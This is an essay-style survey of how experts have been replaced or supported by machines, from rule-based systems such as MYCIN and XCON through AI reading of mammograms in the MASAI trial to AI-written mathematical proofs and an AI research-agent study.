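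In *The Formative Years*, McDermott (1981) describes how he then spent several days learning the task, read two manuals and wrote about 250 rules, which could configure simple orders. He guessed that he had half the knowledge he needed. Five months later the program had about 750 rules, because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

Digital then gave the program its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, nearly all at a finer level of detail than the human configurers worked out, and Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980. The company expected at least 90% of orders to be right, but from May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of them. Some reports resulted from misunderstandings or typing errors,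 but by McDermott's breakdown, roughly a quarter of all orders had probably exposed a fault in the rules or the parts database. The 50 test orders had been far too few to reveal the unusual cases.

One complaint shocked McDermott. When an order lacked a necessary part, the program added it, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. The factory's staff did not want this, because they assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. Nobody had told McDermott about this practice.

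The program improved because Digital could see its mistakes. A technician would notice, for example, if a cabinet had no room for a component. Digital also set up a group of 12 people to run and extend the program. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95 to 98% accurate and saved $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, but Digital clearly thought the program was worth keeping.

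XCON was expensive to maintain because Digital constantly introduced new products, and each could require new rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which works out to about a dozen every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it. Wright (1993) considers this upkeep the most serious drawback of the original approach.

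### What experts could not say

Builders of expert systems called getting rules out of specialists "knowledge acquisition", and by 1984 they regarded it as the main bottleneck. McDermott found that experts, when asked, could describe the structure of the task but left out much of what they knew until they saw the program make a mistake. Then they could explain what was wrong, and usually mentioned several related points. He wrote two parts of the task as fixed procedures after the experts swore they had told him everything about them, but it turned out that the experts had left things out.

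The MYCIN group had the same experience and concluded that specialists criticise rules much better when looking at a particular patient. They tried to let specialists enter rules without help but largely failed, so they relied on intermediaries called knowledge engineers. Correcting a rule could make the program mishandle cases it had previously handled well, so the group recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after each change.

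Disagreement between specialists was a harder problem. The group had no method for reaching a consensus when two specialists thought in different terms. Its best solution was to appoint a "czar" with the final say over the rules. This made the program consistent, but a doctor who consulted it got a single answer to a question that specialists still disputed.

### Dreyfus, Collins and Forsythe

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the bottleneck was permanent. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that people follow rules mainly as beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting a rule. An expert pressed by an interviewer for rules remembers the ones he learned as a beginner, and a program that follows them will be competent at best.

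McDermott's difficulties with his experts support the first part of this argument. The builders' best answer was their programs' performance. They had never claimed that MYCIN thought like a doctor, and it had matched Stanford's specialists on written cases. McDermott could have added that his program did not rely on beginners' rules. It had so many specific rules that it could usually recognise what to do next with very little searching. These results show that builders can reach a high standard in a narrow, well-defined task by adding special cases, but not that they can do so where the special cases never run out.

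In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from written instructions alone; they needed contact with someone who had already built one. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that expert systems seem to contain a whole skill because their users quietly supply the missing part. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, for example, the program asks whether a physician has observed neurological signs such as a stiff neck, and only someone who has learned to examine patients can answer properly.

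The builders conceded much of this when they wrote that MYCIN assumes a cooperative and knowledgeable user. The computer scientist John McCarthy tested it by entering that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient. MYCIN accepted the answer, so a hospital could not have replaced its doctors with MYCIN and a typist.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed people who built expert systems. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) summarises her finding that they treated knowledge as rules that hold everywhere, and so thought it enough to consult one expert or a few. Social scientists, by contrast, tend to see knowledge as something people share and adapt to their circumstances. The factory's way of handling incomplete orders fits this second view well, because it was part of the plant's routine and no configuration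 manual would have included it.

The MYCIN builders were less naive than this criticism implies. They had written that building a knowledge base means inventing new structures as well as recording existing ones, and they had recruited judges from outside Stanford because prescribing habits differ by region. But they still needed one set of rules, and having a czar choose it was the kind of decision that Forsythe thought builders overlooked.

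### The collapse of the market

MYCIN's builders had also taken out its medical rules and kept the part that chained rules together. They used this empty "shell" for lung tests, electronics and tax advice, and in the 1980s companies sold similar shells to businesses. The results varied widely. *AI memories*, a blogger's recollections of the industry on Software Memories, describes one vendor's standard demonstration, a program that chose wine using about 40 rules. The blogger also remembers a man from United Airlines telling a 1984 conference that a pricing system the airline had built for itself was earning over $100 million a year.

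In the late 1980s the market collapsed. Makers of specialised AI computers lost most of their business, many software vendors shrank or closed, and investors and government funders lost interest.

The change in hardware is the easiest cause to identify. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* explains that developers had mainly used costly machines designed for Lisp, the programming language of AI, until vendors moved to personal computers. The move ruined the companies that made the Lisp machines, but it should have helped expert systems, since expensive hardware was one reason nobody used MYCIN.

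Expert systems were brittle. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) note in *Expert Systems* that practical systems relied mostly on ready-made tactics from experts, because reasoning from first principles was too slow for large problems. Such a program cannot work out a case that its rules don't cover. A business can tolerate this if someone checks the output, as Digital's staff did.

Upkeep probably did more damage than inflated promises. Digital could afford a dedicated team to maintain XCON because it had thousands of valuable orders to process, but few companies had a task that justified so much work. The builders themselves considered few tasks suitable. The problem had to be narrow, with a limited vocabulary, and hard enough that people consulted experts about it but not so hard that the experts needed dozens of hours. Vendors promised far more, and many customers must have discovered the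 running costs only after the demonstration. Many companies therefore bought expert systems because of inflated promises and gave them up because of the upkeep. This ranking relies heavily on XCON, because companies rarely published accounts of the systems they abandoned. Rule-based software did survive in banks and insurance companies, though it was usually no longer called an expert system.

### From rules to examples

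The MYCIN group considered having a program learn its rules from past cases but lacked the resources to try. They also saw a technical obstacle, because when a chain of rules gave a wrong answer, an expert had to work out which rule was at fault.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training neural networks from examples. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers instead of written rules. When the network gives a wrong answer for an example, the method calculates how much each number contributed to the error and adjusts that number slightly, then repeats this for many examples. It therefore works even when experts can't state the rules they follow. For tasks such as recognising speech, where people are especially bad at explaining what they do, programs that learned from examples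 eventually did far better than hand-written rules.

Nobody could usefully type WHY to a neural network, because it has no rule about rod-shaped bacteria that a doctor could read and dispute. It has only numbers that affect every answer together. Some researchers kept to methods that learn readable rules from examples, but these worked less well on sounds and pictures. But large rule systems had already become hard to read. The MYCIN group decided not to publish its 450 rules for doctors because they made little sense outside the program, and Digital's engineers were struggling with 6,200 rules.

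Specialists still take part in machine learning. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 machine learning papers that mention experts and found that researchers often use them to label the examples from which a program learns. The papers often do not define who counts as an expert. To label examples, a specialist only has to give answers, which is much easier than explaining them. But if other specialists would disagree with those answers as often as MYCIN's judges disagreed with one another, the program learns one side of a dispute, and it has no list of rules that records the specialist's name and reasons.

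## AI that reads medical images

In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, a breast X-ray that can show cancer before a woman feels a lump. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but breast radiologists are in short supply. Software companies now sell neural networks that do part of this work. Like a radiologist's trained judgment, a network's ability comes from examples rather than stated rules.

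### How a network learns to read a mammogram

A computer stores a mammogram as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. Most networks that read images slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the results. Suppose a filter has three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1. On a patch where every row has the brightness values 10, 10 and 200, the result is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. On an evenly grey patch it is 0, so this filter detects vertical edges.

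Engineers don't choose these weights. The weights start as random numbers and change during training. Later layers of the network apply more filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges and then to larger shapes. The last layer produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, which should be high if the woman has cancer. The training program compares *p* with a label *y*, which is 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. A common measure of the error is:

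error = −[*y* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

If the woman has cancer, the error is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and only about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. The training method, backpropagation, then adjusts every weight like this:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The slope is how steeply the error rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that the engineers pick. Training ends when the errors stop shrinking.

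A radiologist who worked through the network's calculations would find no step that checks whether a lump has a ragged edge. A feature she could name may depend on thousands of weights, each of which also affects how the network responds to other features. Many products mark the suspicious spot, which helps her look in the right place but doesn't explain what is suspicious about it.

A physicist could explain how older recording instruments worked, for example how the levers in Marey's pulse recorder turned the movement of an artery into a curve. Žliobaitė (2025) calls AI methods "learned measurement instruments" because they learn from data how to turn an input into a measurement, instead of using a fixed formula with a physical justification.

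### Where the labels come from

Developers call the labels "ground truth" but know they can be unreliable. *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, an interview and observation study of people who build medical AI, reports that they judge labels partly by the quality of the medical experts' judgments behind them. If radiologists supplied the labels, the network learns to imitate radiologists. It may apply their standards more consistently than they do, as Lewis Goldberg's formulas did with clinicians, but it will also learn any mistake they share. A test against the same labels would count that mistake as correct.

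The developers of Transpara, a widely studied mammography program, had better labels than this. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, with more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers among them. The developers also marked cancers that were visible in earlier mammograms but that radiologists had missed, so the network could learn from those mistakes.

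Even these labels depend on past judgments. A pathologist has to interpret the biopsy, and doctors mostly take biopsies from women whose mammograms looked suspicious to someone. If a cancer is never found, the mammogram counts as normal. Even when a cancer is confirmed, experts have to judge whether it was visible on an earlier mammogram. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. Two radiologists agreed on whether each mammogram was clear, showed minimal signs or had been misread, and on whether the AI had marked the right place.

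### The MASAI trial

The best test of such a system is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which used Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. The hospital's image archive assigned each woman automatically after staff had taken her images, so neither the staff nor the women knew the group, although the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

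Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. Its developers had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score, so the score is a ranking, not a probability of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which they saw only after looking at the unmarked images. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

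Lång and her colleagues published an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group. It shows how well the scores sorted that group:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 2 |

The table may overstate the software's performance. Women with low scores had only one reader, who knew the score was low and so may have missed cancers that a second or more suspicious reader would have found. To find out, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and their number was the trial's main outcome.

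*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the results of two years of follow-up.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
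|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 338 / (338 + 82). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would have needed 4.6 months to do the readings avoided in the interim analysis alone.

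A trial of AI-supported mammography screening provides good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without missing many more cancers. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and they narrowly succeeded, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial does not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers announced in The Lancet's press release, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the reduction as non-significant.

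The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so without AI most of the extra ones would presumably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have become dangerous later, but others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those would have led to needless treatment and inflated the sensitivity figure. It is reassuring that most of the extra cancers were invasive, and that the AI group had no more of the mildest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to spread. Results from later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers would have been found later without AI.

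MASAI tested one version of one program, on one make of machine, with mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. They have kept the mammograms to test newer versions of the software, but that won't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, who welcomed the results but noted that the trial had not assessed long-term outcomes or whether the software is worth its cost.

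Health services are already using or testing AI in breast cancer screening, before all the questions about it have been answered. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to use it. England is running its own trial first, with nearly 700,000 women, to see whether one specialist with AI can replace two specialists for most images. In NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the national cancer director promises that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

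### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Radiologists have used computers to mark suspicious spots since the 1990s. Lång and colleagues recount that the earlier software raised the number of false alarms, and that one study found it increased the detection of in situ cancers but not of invasive ones. Screening programmes could not justify keeping it.

The designers of MASAI intended the AI's scores to influence radiologists. Low scores would make radiologists less likely to call back healthy women, and high scores would make them less likely to overlook cancers. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer even when it is wrong. MASAI's overall results suggest that the influence did no net harm, but they could still include many cases in which a wrong score changed a correct reading.

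In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they often followed it anyway, so the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

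Radiologists can also give good advice too little weight. In another 2023 experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and other economists had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They gave their own impressions too much weight and treated the AI's predictions as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. The economists concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

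The two experiments seem to conflict, but they used different tasks, and Dratsch's team made its wrong suggestions on purpose. A radiologist can also accept a bad suggestion and reject a good one in the same morning, because she can't see why the software gave its answer and so has little to help her tell them apart.

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the radiologists have given theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, radiologists met to discuss the case even if neither reader had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' independence, but they still have to do all the initial readings, so hospitals short of staff prefer MASAI's arrangement.

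### Losing the skill

A doctor can correct the software only if she can still do the task herself. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark them on the screen as the camera moves. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors who had worked with such a system became worse at finding adenomas without it.

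Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. A study, which Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. A comment published with the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Oncology News, *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*).

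Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, is more cautious. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups differed. They also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors look for growths, and a doctor who hurries finds fewer. Detection was already low before doctors began using AI, so the result may not apply in the United States, where the target is 35%. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, and doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

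The difference in the proportion of men between the groups can't explain the fall in detection. Men have more adenomas than women, and the later group had more men, so detection should have risen. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the fall became slightly larger. Differences they did not measure could still matter, but the finding deserves serious attention.

It is less certain that the doctors lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of 28 years. They may have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to its help. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was marking growths. Patients examined without AI would be worse off in either case, but doctors could recover quickly if the problem is attention.

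The finding also matters for the trials that support AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If the doctors in those trials had already got used to AI, their results without it may have been unusually poor, which would exaggerate the benefit. Zhou thinks nobody can judge this without checking how each trial was run. MASAI may have the same weakness, because the same radiologists read images for both groups. It also could not show what will happen to radiologists who train with AI from the start.

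### What counts as objective in a clinic and on a dig

In *Trained Judgements* (2024), Anichini and Kotras report what they saw and heard in French radiology departments and at archaeological sites. The radiologists valued AI when it settled a doubt but not when it forced every body into one of two categories. Their detection tools had a particular definition of a "normal" body built in, and this conflicted with medical practice. Rudolf Grashey had faced a similar problem in deciding which X-rays to print as normal.

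The archaeologists, who were using AI to predict where people had lived on a prehistoric site, had a different difficulty. Archaeologists disagree about much of the knowledge that such a prediction relies on. A radiologist can often check a reading against a biopsy, but archaeologists cannot observe where prehistoric people camped. They treated predictions as sources of new clues rather than final answers, and found AI worthwhile when it brought in scientific data from outside their field and made them reconsider their own assumptions.

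Anichini and Kotras conclude that AI tools aren't objective in themselves and become objective only in particular settings. This persuasively describes how professionals come to accept a tool. But a tool's accuracy doesn't depend on local custom, because the interval cancers in MASAI would have appeared whatever the radiologists thought of the software. The archaeologists have no equivalent check, so they have to rely more on their standards.

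### Who is liable

Suppose the software marks a spot, the radiologist dismisses it, and the patient turns out to have cancer. In most countries, a court would decide whether the radiologist was negligent by asking whether a competent colleague would have taken more care. The software's mark would be evidence, but it would not settle the case. According to a 2019 article by Price, Gerke and Cohen, American doctors who give standard care are usually safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something else, but those who depart from standard care because of bad advice from an AI are probably liable. Under these rules, the legally safest policy is to follow the AI only when it recommends standard care. If using AI becomes standard care, ignoring it will become riskier.

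Jurors may be more likely to blame a radiologist for missing something that an AI found. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Radiologists who know this have a reason to call back every woman whose mammogram the software marks, even when they are confident the mark is wrong.

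The patient may also be able to sue the manufacturer or the hospital, the latter for example for using the software on patients it was not designed for. It is hard to prove that a network is defective when nobody can explain its answer. A 2024 European Union directive treats software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively hard. It applies to products sold from December 2026. In Sweden, an insurance scheme compensates many avoidable injuries without proof of negligence, so patients can often be paid without a court deciding who was to blame.

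### What a signature is worth

Lång and colleagues describe leaving the final decision to radiologists as a practical way to meet existing legal requirements. This guarantees that a patient can complain about a specific person, but the radiologist can give reasons only for her own part in the decision. She can point to what she saw in the image but can't explain why the software scored it 4 instead of 10. People who aren't named on her report set the threshold for a second reading, and the score of 4 meant that no colleague looked at the image after her.

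The signature can also become a formality. A radiologist who read only examinations with scores of 1 to 7, at 50 an hour, would work for about 100 hours for each cancer she found. Staying alert for that long is very difficult, and if she misses it, she will get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash, because she takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

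The interim analysis of MASAI provides some evidence that its radiologists were making decisions rather than automatically approving the software's. The software flagged 490 examinations as extremely risky. The radiologists had been told to call these women back unless the alarm was obviously false, but they overruled the software in 301 cases and called back only 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. A hospital could check whether such overrulings were right by following the women for two years and counting the cancers. If it did this for every overruled alarm, and had radiologists record an opinion before seeing the software's score, it would know whether their review was protecting patients.

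## AI-written proofs and research papers

Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for an outcome, because each step should follow from earlier ones by rules they all accept. A screening programme, by contrast, may need two years to find out whether its software missed a cancer. A reader who works through every step of a proof doesn't, in principle, need to trust its author, but some proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. This was a problem for decades before AI systems began writing proofs.

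### Two proofs that readers could not check

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They argued that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that any such map containing one of these arrangements could be shrunk to a smaller one that also needed five colours. There could therefore be no smallest map needing five colours, and so no map that needed them.

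Many mathematicians were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem because nobody could repeat the computer's part by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment, as physicists do. The part that Appel and Haken had done by hand was also hard to check. In the 1990s four other mathematicians tried to read the proof, gave up, and worked out a simpler one that still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner checked a version of the simpler proof, including its calculations, with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step.

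The second proof concerned Johannes Kepler's 1611 claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 with the help of large computer calculations, but the full proof did not appear until 2006. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, explain that the referees found it hard to check every step reliably. The referees tested many particular claims and gained "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right, but never fully certified the proof.

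Hales responded by starting a project to produce a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines this as a proof in which every inference has been checked back to the basic axioms of mathematics. A large international team completed the project in 2014. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one. Its members don't claim that the 1998 proof was free of errors, because they had rewritten it to make it easier to formalise.

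### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians using a proof assistant start with a formal statement, which is the theorem written in a language with no ambiguity. Hales and his colleagues gave every ball a radius of 1 and described a packing by the centres of its balls, which had to be at least 2 apart. Their statement is that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every distance *r* of at least 1:

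number of centres within distance *r* of the origin ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *c* × *r*²

A sphere of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of one ball. If balls fill 74% of it (π/√18 is about 0.74), it holds about 0.74 × *r*³ of them. The term with *c* allows for balls near the edge, which matter less as the sphere grows.

The proof assistant also needs a proof object, a complete record of the proof in elementary steps. People rarely write this out themselves, and instead write a script with instructions such as "simplify this equation", which the software expands into those steps. The script can come from anywhere, including a neural network's guesses, because a small program called the kernel then checks every step. The kernel of HOL Light, which the team used for most of the Kepler proof, has ten rules of inference, three axioms and only a few hundred lines of code, so experts can examine all of it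 or write another checker. The Kepler team replayed the main part of the proof in a second program, and a university repeated the longest calculation, which had taken about 5,000 processor-hours.

A sound kernel rejects false steps even from a careless or dishonest author, so readers no longer need to judge the author's care and honesty, as Boyle's readers had to judge his. They do need to trust the kernel and the people who check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose the team had required any two centres to be at least 2 apart but forgotten to specify that the two must be different. Every centre is at distance 0 from itself, so only a packing with no balls would qualify, and the kernel would have accepted a proof that covered only that case.

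To guard against such slips, the Kepler team also proved that its definitions of distance, square roots and π behave as expected. The team thought the proof's greatest weakness was a single statement that someone had translated by hand from one proof assistant to another. Its article quotes advice that an auditor "must assume malicious intent", since someone under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw in the software.

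Most recent AI-written proofs use the proof assistant Lean. An author can type "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, so a reader should check that no "sorry" remains. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's proofs of ten long-unsolved problems, released in August 2026, contained none. On a public leaderboard run by Lean, people review each new problem and software verifies the solutions.

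### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

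OpenAI provided Lean proofs for all ten of its August results, but for only about 42% of the main results in its October release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain problems. The company promised to correct any problems quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

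It had to do so within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that the three manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

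Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. These failures don't make a result with a valid Lean proof any less certain, but they matter for the rest, just as unpublished experiments do in psychology. Suppose a model solves 350 of 4,000 problems, and whoever screens its answers wrongly accepts 1% of the other 3,650. About 37 false results will then be published, nearly one in ten of all those published.

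Specialists have examined only part of the release. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard told New Scientist that he had looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other mathematicians. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

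The most closely studied result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims a weaker "quasi-Riemann" result, that none has a real part above 7/8, and a second sets the limit at 11/12. The proof draws on Alexander Dunn's techniques, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. Dunn said in October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, found no completed journal review of both manuscripts by 29 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts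 have worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

Lean can check a proof, but it can't determine whether the result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. Lean's kernel would have accepted those solutions even though they weren't new.

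OpenAI formed an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which advised it on how to publish its AI-written math papers. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the panel confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel had not endorsed them.

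*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments for the ten results OpenAI released in August, but that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness. Taking responsibility carries little risk when a proof assistant's kernel has checked the proofs. It means more for an unformalised proof, because mathematicians may spend months on a flawed proof that OpenAI can withdraw in a day.

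### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. A machine learning paper, for example, needs a worthwhile question, a fair test and a conclusion that the results support, and no program can yet verify all of that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore relied on expert reviewers. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors, who knew the questions best, then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

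One question concerned the structure and control of the personalities that chatbots adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is facing data unlike the data it knows. Since neither paper was public, the agents could not look up the answer. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, more for experiments on rented processors, and full access to the web. The authors gave these scores:

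| Criterion | Chatbot personalities | Changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing machines and did not hide bad results. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personality agent had planned to spend about 40 hours exploring and stopped after five. The other agent tried a few possible warning signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal was available inside the model. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

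Both agents could get criticism from AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't start over with a better experiment. Both finished with more than half of their credit for using the model unspent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents' reviewing program is somewhat reassuring, because it was given only the finished paper and produced similar criticisms. But it might have rejected good papers too, and the study had none to test it on. Anonymous review would not have settled the matter either, since two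 NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

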